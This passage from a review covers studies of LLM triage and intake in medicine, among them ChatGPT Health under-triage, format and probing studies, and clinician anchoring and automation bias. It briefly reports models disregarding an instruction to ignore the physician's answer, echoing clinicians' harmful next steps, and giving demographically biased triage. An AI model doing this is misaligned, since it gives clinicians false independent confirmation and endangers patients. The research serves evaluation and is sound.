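All 64 of those answers were about an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can follow missed insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health often mentioned a warning sign in its explanation, then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In a further 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it never set the urgency too low. The 51.6% figure is therefore evidence of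 a problem with emergencies that develop gradually, but a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

Pulse reported OpenAI's response that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that an open conversation might have produced more qualified advice. But they expect real users to get worse results because people often leave out symptoms, as Bean and colleagues' trial also found.

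### The same cases in free text

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the required letter had affected the results. Their two studies seem at first to contradict each other.

The first used 17 new scenarios, which LLMs wrote under a physician's direction. Five models answered them under exam-style rules like those in the original study, and also when they were presented as ordinary patient messages with no restrictions on the answer. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under the exam rules and 70.1% in free text.

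The difference was much bigger in one asthma case, where the researchers changed only the form of the answer. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they answered in free text. Two Claude models recommended it in all 25 attempts with either format.

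The second study used the 60 original cases, without the variations in race, sex and other details. Six models answered each case in four formats. For two of the formats, the researchers prompted an LLM to rewrite each case in a patient's words and keep the facts the same. A physician checked the rewrites and found that eight had altered the content or urgency, so the researchers replaced them.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Level within the accepted range | Emergency answers under-triaged |
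|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with short explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the cases in a patient's words, the models this time did better when forced to give a letter, staying within the accepted range 84.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% when they wrote freely. In free text, they under-triaged emergencies at a rate close to the 51.6% in the original study.

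The two studies' results differ partly because they used different cases. The first study's scenarios were new, and some of its patient messages left out measurements, while the second kept every fact. The first study's two conditions also differed in the general instructions to the model, not only in the form of the answer. The asthma result comes from a single invented case. When the second study tested the original asthma case without measurements, models chose emergency care in four of 12 attempts under the exam rules and in one of 18 in free text.

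Scoring also matters, because free-text answers have to be interpreted. The researchers had two LLMs assign a letter to the main recommendation in each free-text answer, ignoring advice about what to do if things changed. For the patient with symptoms of DKA but no test results, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately and be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The LLM judges often scored this as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the models being tested had to choose a letter for the same patient message, they chose D every time.

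The scale has no letter for "today", so someone who needs care within hours fits neither C nor D well. A small difference in how a judge reads an answer can determine whether it counts as a sensible plan or a missed emergency. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage in these four cases received a C.

By the researchers' count of key phrases, about 60% of all the free-text answers were conditional plans of this kind. These plans often came with questions, and 37% of answers asked the patient at least one. The models lacked facts that would settle how urgent the case was, such as a glucose reading or whether an inhaler had worked. In a real conversation, the patient could supply those facts and the model could revise its advice. The test stopped after one message, so the judges had to score a provisional answer as if it were final.

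The safety of a conditional plan depends on whether the patient can understand it, take the right measurement and act on the result, perhaps alone and frightened in the middle of the night. Someone without a glucose meter may decide to wait despite the advice. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a physician judged 20 of a small sample of 23 answers to be safe, but no patient tried to follow them.

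The right answers are also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients, but the physician who reviewed the replication thought the asthma patient didn't clearly need an emergency department. Reviewing 15 contested answers from across the cases, the physician chose a level of urgency within the accepted range only six times. One reviewer can't overturn the judgement of three, but doctors may disagree about some of the answers counted as the models' errors.

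The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health judges urgency well either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't use the product in Australia, so they tested other models directly. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. Each format also made a model write a new answer, so the researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the scoring.

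A preliminary test suggests that instructions matter as much as format. The models were told to reason like a front-line clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needs care. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest in either study, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 66.7%, compared with 81.7% when it was simply forced to answer with a letter. Each model answered each case only once, so these figures are rough.

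### Where the urgency gets lost

A companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), looked inside three smaller open-weight models as they answered the same 60 cases. Its aim was to find out whether asking for a letter changes how a model represents the case or only how it produces an answer.

Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from a model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. While a model was processing the patient's description, the probes ranked an emergency case above a non-emergency one at least 95% of the time with either format. Just before the model began its answer, that figure ranged from 49% to 88% depending on the model, where 50% is chance.

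Information about urgency was present in the models, but it was harder to read at the point where they began to answer. This resembles Srirag and colleagues' finding that models can extract facts without using them well. The weaker signal doesn't explain the effect of the letter, though, because the signal weakened by about the same amount before a free-text answer. The researchers also found other activity at that point that seemed to relate to the multiple-choice instructions, but altering some of it in one model changed at most two of 60 answers, so its role remains uncertain.

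The effect of the format differed between models here too. The smallest model and a larger one from the same family were both right 71.7% of the time in free text, but when answering with a letter, the smallest scored 55.0% and the larger one 81.7%. The third model showed no clear difference. Shuffling which letter stood for which recommendation raised the smallest model's accuracy to 69.8%, so much of its problem lay in the answer list itself.

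### Details that should not change the urgency

A model that responds to a patient's circumstances may also respond to details that don't affect how soon the patient needs care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test of this by Omar and colleagues (2025), who gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions, with the same clinical facts but different social or demographic descriptions of the patient.

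The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines didn't justify these differences.

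Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex in ChatGPT Health. Among cases that clearly needed care within 48 hours or sooner, its answers under-triaged Black patients 17.0% of the time and white patients 14.3% of the time. But there were few errors to compare, and the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, June 2026) reports a newer test of several LLM methods for emergency triage. The LLMs coped with missing data better than conventional machine learning did, but the paper's title describes their bias as pervasive.

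Reassurance from other people had a clearer effect. Some versions of the ChatGPT Health cases included a comment from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. Where two neighbouring urgency levels were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with the comment and 3.3% without it. Nearly all the shifted answers were still acceptable, and the comment had no significant effect in cases with only one right answer.

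Claude Opus 4.6 reacted more strongly to the same comments when Fraile Navarro and colleagues added them to two of the original emergencies. In the DKA case without test results, it recommended emergency care in all eight versions that lacked the comment and in only one of the eight that included it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. A relative's view can be relevant, since someone who lives with the patient may notice that she is confused, but a remark that it's probably nothing shouldn't outweigh symptoms of DKA.

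Even normal test results can mislead a model. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a 27-year-old man described suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions of the case without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests, which don't measure suicide risk.

The way a patient writes could also distract a model. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' second study, putting the cases into a patient's words and asking for only a one-letter answer gave slightly better results than the original prompt. That is mildly reassuring, but the rewritten messages were clear and complete, so the results don't show how a model would treat someone who writes in fragments or has limited English.

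Some facts about a patient's life should change a model's answer, while others should not. Anna's sex and ethnicity shouldn't affect how soon a doctor sees her, but skipping her insulin should, and so perhaps should having nobody at home who could call for help. Homelessness is no reason to order an invasive procedure, but it may be a good reason to see someone sooner or to choose a medicine that doesn't need a fridge.

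Ramaswamy and colleagues also added barriers to care, such as problems with insurance, transport or work, and found no significant effect on the urgency level. That may be correct, because lacking a car doesn't change how ill a patient is. But they scored only the urgency level, and a patient without a car may need different advice about how to get to a doctor.

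## What clinicians do with a triage label or an AI recommendation

Suppose Anna's doctor reads "routine: tiredness, type 2 diabetes" before ringing her. He could consider only explanations that fit that label, which is anchoring. He could accept a suggestion from the software, such as a larger insulin dose, even though Anna's answers should have led him to reject it, which is automation bias. Or he could spend the call typing and scrolling, and miss her hesitation when he asks about her evenings. A better-worded label might reduce anchoring, but it wouldn't help a doctor who is distracted by the screen.

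### A label written before the doctor arrives

The best evidence on anchoring concerns a label that nurses write. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) covers 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath at 104 VA facilities in the United States between 2011 and 2018. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill and needs different treatment.

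Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a short "patient visit reason". Usually this mentioned only the breathlessness, but in 4.1% of visits it also mentioned heart failure. All the patients already had that diagnosis, so the mention should have told the doctor little. These are the results after adjustment for differences between the patients:

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
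|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested about a third fewer patients for an embolism when the nurse had mentioned heart failure. But those patients also had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for a clot, so doctors might have been right to test them less.

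Ly and colleagues adjusted for the risk factors in the records. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so the result can't simply reflect some doctors testing less than others. The last row of the table most strongly supports a causal reading. If the patients with the mention had been a third less likely to have an embolism, their 30-day rate should have been nearly 0.4 percentage points lower. It was 0.06 points higher, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.23 to 0.36) excludes a drop that large. Doctors seem to have tested these patients less even though their risk was about the same.

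The doctor may instead be responding to the patient rather than the nurse's note, since a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. The evidence of delayed diagnosis is also weaker than the size of the study suggests. Only about 4,400 patients had heart failure mentioned in the nurse's note, and about two of them had an embolism diagnosed in the emergency department, compared with the 11 or so expected from the rate among the other patients. Nobody knows whether the delays harmed anyone.

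Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's signs and symptoms rather than a specific diagnosis. Many symptom checkers instead offer a list of likely conditions.

The study can't supply a value for *c* in the formula, the chance that a missing fact stays missing, because it counted tests for a clot and not questions about patients' lives. But the worked example, in which better intake questions cut M from 60% to 48%, gives an idea of how much damage a label could do. If a label then stopped doctors from ever recovering a missing fact, *c* would be 1 and M would be

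0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.3 ≈ 55%.

That is still slightly better than the 60% before the questions improved. With the original questions and the same label, M would be

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%.

Anchoring therefore does most damage when the form has asked very little, as Anna's did.

### When the advice is wrong

Many clinics rely on a clinician to review the software's output before it affects the patient's care. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that this assumes people are effective and consistent reviewers, which is not always true.

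*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. To test how the physicians handled wrong advice, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases available to half of them. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

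Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered a set in which half the recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Because only half the recommendations were flawed, the drop in the affected cases was probably about twice as large.

Some of that gap may reflect missed help rather than harm from wrong advice. The trial offered every physician AI advice, so its results can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice.

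An experiment with mammograms, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This experiment resembles triage more closely than the Pakistani one does, because the suggestion was a single category on a fixed scale. But its design was unusually likely to mislead the radiologists, because the suggestions were all correct at first and then often wrong.

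A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may not be deferring to it, since the doctor might have made the same mistake unaided. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid health service held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. The assistant made suggestions in every consultation, but these were shown to the doctor in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and hidden in the other 120.

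When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the suggestion was visible (57%) and 19 of 47 where it was hidden (40%). Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers might have counted all 29 matches as automation bias, although most would probably have happened anyway. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

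Overall, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their three answers 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They did slightly worse with it in the easiest quarter of cases, though that was an exploratory result. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Explaining AI advice doesn't reliably prevent it from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even with visual explanations. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

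### Forming a view first

If a suggestion sways doctors, asking for their own opinion first might protect them. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis of each written case before answering. The other answered first, then read the analysis and could revise.

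Physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's output. The difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of ten points or more. Physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

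Anchoring may still have occurred. The AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians who moved towards its answer usually improved. The order should matter most when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors. None of these studies has tested deliberately wrong LLM advice in both orders.

Letting the clinician go first also has a drawback, because the clinician's view can sway the AI. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. The AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had seen them and only 3% where it hadn't. The AI had been told to ignore the physician's answer but did not always do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that models frequently repeated harmful next steps that a clinician had proposed, and that letting them reason for longer reduced the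 harm. A physician may mistake such agreement for an independent second opinion when the AI is partly repeating the physician's own view. A simple precaution would be to collect the physician's view first but hide it from the model until the model has finished.

Bad advice can still mislead physicians who have already committed to an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw a response with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with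 Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, had five junior endocrinologists reconsider rare cases after reading an AI's analysis. The endocrinologists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes where the AI had disagreed with them, but they sometimes adopted its errors.

### Attention drawn to the screen

A doctor can disagree with what is on the screen and still spend the appointment looking at it. The classic study of this problem, *Computer templates in chronic disease management* (2012) by Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and Roberts, examined 36 consultations between nurses and patients with long-term conditions at two English general practices. The researchers filmed 12 of these consultations while recording the computer screen. The nurses used templates, which are electronic forms that list what to check and record for each disease.

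Many of the consultations came to resemble bureaucratic encounters, focused mainly on completing the fields. What patients said about their lives became separate items of data. The templates also influenced what counted as the patient's disease and as good care, so a problem with no field could easily seem irrelevant. Some nurses avoided this by using the prompts where they fitted the patient's own account.

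This is close to the worry about Anna, but the study had no comparison group of nurses working without templates, so it can't show how much of the behaviour the template caused. English practices also earned part of their income by recording the same information, so a nurse with a paper checklist and the same targets might have behaved in much the same way.

Intake software could even leave doctors freer to listen, because it collects the patient's answers before the appointment, whereas doctors have to complete a template while the patient is in the room. Whether it does will depend on how much the doctor has to check and correct during the appointment.

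Newer studies provide little evidence about attention. In the Madrid simulation, consultations averaged 364 seconds with the AI assistant and 329 without it, a 10.7% increase. The screen showed a changing list of diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. Doctors could have spent the extra half-minute reading the screen or asking the patient more questions. Cusacovich and colleagues didn't measure where the doctors were looking, and because the patients were simulated, the study couldn't show whether real patients would have felt ignored.

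### The Penda Health trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of LLM advice in ordinary primary care, run at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health operates in and around Nairobi. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Over 12 weeks in 2025, 52 of them worked with a tool called AI Consult and 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

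AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, checked what the officer typed into the patient's record and responded automatically. A green signal meant it had found no problem, yellow a minor problem and red a critical one. The officer could read the advice, copy parts of it into the record or ignore it.

The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

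Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction may have reversed because patients were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

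The panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. Some of this improvement may be in how the notes were written, because officers could copy the tool's text into the notes the panel rated. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, against a cost of four cents for the LLM.

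Patients were equally satisfied in the two groups, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in each. Agweyu and colleagues cite a parallel study of the same clinics, in which officers felt that the tool made them more thorough without harming their rapport with patients. Patients never saw the tool, which may be why they noticed no difference.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts to see what the officers had done about them:

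| | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it in part | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |

The officers clearly still used their own judgement, as they followed the machine's advice only partly or not at all in 805 of the 1,000 cases. The panel thought that they should have followed it more, and considered their response clinically unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included all 195 cases in which an officer followed the advice fully, at least 521 of the other 805 decisions were unjustified in the panel's view.

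An officer may set aside standard advice for a good reason that she never types, for example that the patient can't pay for a test. Person-centred care requires adapting advice in this way, but a reviewer working from the record could mistake it for neglect.

AI Consult has a similar limitation, because it uses only what the officer enters. If a man with diabetes can't read his syringe and she doesn't ask about it, the tool can't take that into account. It could suggest that she ask, but the researchers didn't measure whether it ever led officers to discover such facts.

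### Advice that clinicians ignore

The red alerts in Nairobi fit an older pattern. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of warnings about drug interactions, allergies and doses, and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. The natural reply to the worry about automation bias is that if clinicians dismiss most computer warnings, a triage label seems unlikely to replace their own judgement.

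Clinicians can be right to override an alert, since many warnings are irrelevant to the patient. But they also discount advice that would have helped them. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and his team. An AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its output didn't improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar calls this automation neglect. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and did harm when it was uncertain.

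### Why both happen at once

The same group of clinicians can rely on software too much and too little. In the dermatology study, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right in 171 cases. The physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of them (36%). They gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The physicians changed their minds when the advice convinced them, rather than trusting or distrusting all of it, and wrong advice sometimes convinced them.

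Asking clinicians to trust software more, or less, would therefore replace one kind of error with the other. A physician who always deferred to CORA would have corrected all 171 wrong answers but made all 48 right ones wrong, a net gain of 123. Physicians using their own judgement achieved a net gain of 93 in the same cases, so always deferring would have done better.

Deferring to the AI helped because it was right more often than the clinicians when they disagreed. The text of the questions they answered contained the relevant facts, but Anna's intake summary lacks the most important one, which her doctor can get by asking her. The more often software works from an incomplete account, the more harm deference will do, however well the software reasons.

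Both kinds of error become rarer only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians relied heavily on whether CORA's sources seemed to support its answer:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

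This was a sensible rule, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they did not. But the rule failed badly when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. There were few cases, and nobody assigned supportive sources at random. A physician already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been quicker to see support for it, so the sources may have had less influence than the table suggests.

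The timing of the advice probably matters too. An alert usually interrupts doctors after they have made a decision, and they can carry on by dismissing it. A triage label arrives before they have decided anything, so they can save effort by accepting it. If doctors tend to take the easier course, they will ignore many alerts and accept many labels. Anna's doctor could accept the label "routine" and ask no further questions, while an alert about missed insulin would give him more to do. No trial has compared alerts and labels directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

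In the formula, *c* rises when the doctor trusts a label too much, and *d*, the chance that he overlooks a fact he has received, rises when he ignores a warning. One intake system could raise both by putting a bold urgency level at the top of the page and Anna's remark about her nights in the fourth paragraph. Clinicians in the Chicago trial of prompts also often left known facts out of their plans.

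### How much of this is about intake

Ly and colleagues studied a real intake label, but a nurse wrote it. The trials in Pakistan, Madrid and Nairobi, and the studies of radiologists, dermatologists and endocrinologists, tested advice about diagnosis or treatment. Applying their results to a triage label means assuming that clinicians treat "routine" much as they treat a suggested disease. That assumption is reasonable because a category alone was enough to mislead experienced readers in the mammogram experiment.

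Some emergency departments already use AI to suggest the triage label. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool that shows the triage nurse a recommended level from 1 to 5, with a short explanation, within seconds. The tool estimates the patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission from age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and current medical problems. Nurses can choose another level. The level they choose shapes the patient's early care, so a mistake could pass from the software to the nurse and then to the doctor, with each person assuming that somebody has already checked.

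There is little direct evidence on how AI intake affects doctors' thinking. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the trial of PreA, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but doctors who wrote their own notes could still have asked fewer questions.

Weiner's team has the right method for testing whether a label stops doctors from asking further questions. An actor would play the same patient at every visit and drop the same hint about trouble at home. The researchers would randomise whether the doctor first saw an AI-written label or only the patient's own words. In the team's 2010 study, physicians followed up 51% of such hints. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 41%, researchers would need about 390 visits in each group, and more if each doctor saw several actors.

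## Trials of conversational AI intake before the appointment

The strongest evidence against the worry that rigid AI intake undermines person-centred care comes from studies in which real patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a doctor. If AI intake made doctors attend to a label instead of the person, patients would probably notice. In the largest of these trials, patients rated their doctors as more attentive after using the chatbot.

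### The PreA trial

Patients in China often go to a hospital specialist without seeing a GP first, so the specialist has no referral letter to start from. PreA, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, is meant to fill that gap. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of it in early 2025 with 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Researchers approached people in the waiting rooms and assigned them to use PreA alone, use it with help from a medical assistant, or go straight to the consultation. The analysis covers 2,069 people, about a fifth of them patients' carers.

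Participants typed or spoke to PreA on a phone for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. The specialist spent an average of 15 seconds on the report. It was shown on the patient's phone, which made it harder to copy into the notes.

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
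| Patient: ease of communication | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patient: doctor's attentiveness | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Patient: doctor's personal regard | 4.02 | 3.43 |
| Patient: satisfaction | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Specialist: how much the report helped | 3.69 | 1.73 |

All ratings are out of five. The groups with and without an assistant had almost the same results, so most participants evidently managed PreA by themselves.

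These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that AI intake undermines person-centred care. The specialists saw the AI's suggested diagnoses just before meeting each patient, when anchoring seems most likely, yet their patients still felt that the specialists listened better.

### What the ratings measured

Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and some may have given higher ratings because they had received something new. Specialists could also tell which patients had used it, because the comparison group's reports contained only age and sex. Reports with so little information could hardly help anyone, which explains much of the gap in the last row of the table.

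A bigger problem is that the trial compared a chatbot with no intake at all, so it can't show whether the conversation mattered. A one-page paper questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit. In *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, Sorin and Klang (2026) recommend comparing AI intake with a brief form that clinicians receive at the same stage.

The researchers wrote their own questionnaire, which measured patient-centredness by how the conversation felt. Of Mead and Bower's five dimensions of person-centred care, these measures come closest to the therapeutic alliance. They don't show whether the specialist learned anything about the patient's circumstances or planned around them. Weiner's group, using actors posing as patients, found that a doctor can do well on one and badly on the other.

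Still, the alliance is part of person-centred care, and in a randomised trial, patients felt more respected by their doctors after using a chatbot. This is good evidence that AI intake need not damage the alliance. However, patients with high incomes and families at paediatric clinics reported no clear difference in how attentive the doctor was.

### Seventy-six seconds

Consultations after PreA were 1.27 minutes shorter, or about 76 seconds. Counting the time specialists spent reading the reports, they gave each patient

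3.14 + 0.25 = 3.39 minutes, compared with 4.41 + 0.07 = 4.48 minutes without PreA,

which is a saving of 24%. The patients' side looks different. They spent 3.51 minutes with the chatbot and 3.14 with the doctor, about 50% more time in total than patients who only saw the doctor.

One interpretation is that PreA asked the routine questions, so the doctor didn't have to repeat them. Patients then had more time to give their account, and the doctor missed nothing by being quicker. Alternatively, a doctor who had already read a tidy history and a likely diagnosis may have stopped asking questions sooner. In the formula, the chatbot would lower *a*, the chance that the patient leaves a fact out, while the shorter visit would raise *c*, the chance that a missing fact stays missing. Nobody recorded the consultations, so the trial can't separate these effects.

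Specialists in the PreA trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who weren't taking part, which suggests that the time saved went to seeing more patients. The researchers matched these doctors instead of randomising them, so other differences may have contributed. If the hospitals did use the time this way, little of it was left for longer conversations. That may be the right choice for a hospital with a full waiting room, since it shortens the wait for other patients. A clinic that wanted PreA to make care more personal would have to set aside some of the saved time for talking with patients.

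Sorin and Klang warn against treating a shorter visit as a success in itself. If intake reveals a problem the patient had never mentioned, the appointment may need to be longer.

### Looking for the chatbot in the doctors' notes

The PreA researchers also tested whether specialists had adopted the chatbot's conclusions. Using two-thirds of 876 sets of clinical notes, they trained a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA (576 sets) from notes on patients who hadn't (300 sets). They then tested it on the rest. If specialists had been adopting PreA's assessments, their notes on PreA patients should have shared patterns that the classifier could learn.

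The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of PreA notes it found (recall) with the share of its "PreA" labels that were right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

It scored 0.57. For comparison, tossing a coin for each note would find half of the PreA notes, and about 66% of the notes it labelled "PreA" would be correct because 66% of all the notes were. Its F1 would be

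2 × 0.66 × 0.5 ÷ (0.66 + 0.5) ≈ 0.57.

The classifier was therefore no better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences when they looked separately at history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment.

This makes a large, consistent change in specialists' notes unlikely. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because specialists could defer to PreA and still write notes that look like any others if it tended to suggest the diagnoses they commonly make.

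A second analysis compared each PreA report with the specialist's own notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist hadn't written one down. When both gave a diagnosis, they agreed more than nine times out of ten. PreA may usually have been right, or the specialists may have followed it. The PreA trial can't show which, because unlike the Madrid simulation, it had no hidden suggestions for comparison.

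Before the trial, the researchers had tried to adapt PreA to local practice by training a version of it on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics, but the retrained version performed worse. In 300 simulated cases, it failed to offer a needed diagnosis 30% of the time, its history-taking score fell from 4.56 to 3.86 out of five, and it picked up the clinicians' unfriendly tone. The experiment didn't measure attention to patients' circumstances, but that could easily suffer too, because a model trained on doctors who seldom ask about missed appointments will probably learn not to ask about them.

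### Teaching patients to use the chatbot

Some of the same researchers ran a companion trial in the community, reported in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). They developed the chatbot, P&P Care, with patients, carers and health workers. In early workshops, patients said they did not know how to start, what information the chatbot needed or how to correct it. One worried that giving the wrong information would ruin the consultation.

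The team made short video lessons on these problems and tested them on 2,113 people in 11 provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Everyone consulted the chatbot, but only half, chosen at random, had access to the lessons first. Assessors then read the conversations, without knowing who had seen the lessons, and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of five with the lessons and 2.34 without. People with the lessons also had longer conversations, averaging about 1,500 words compared with 1,220.

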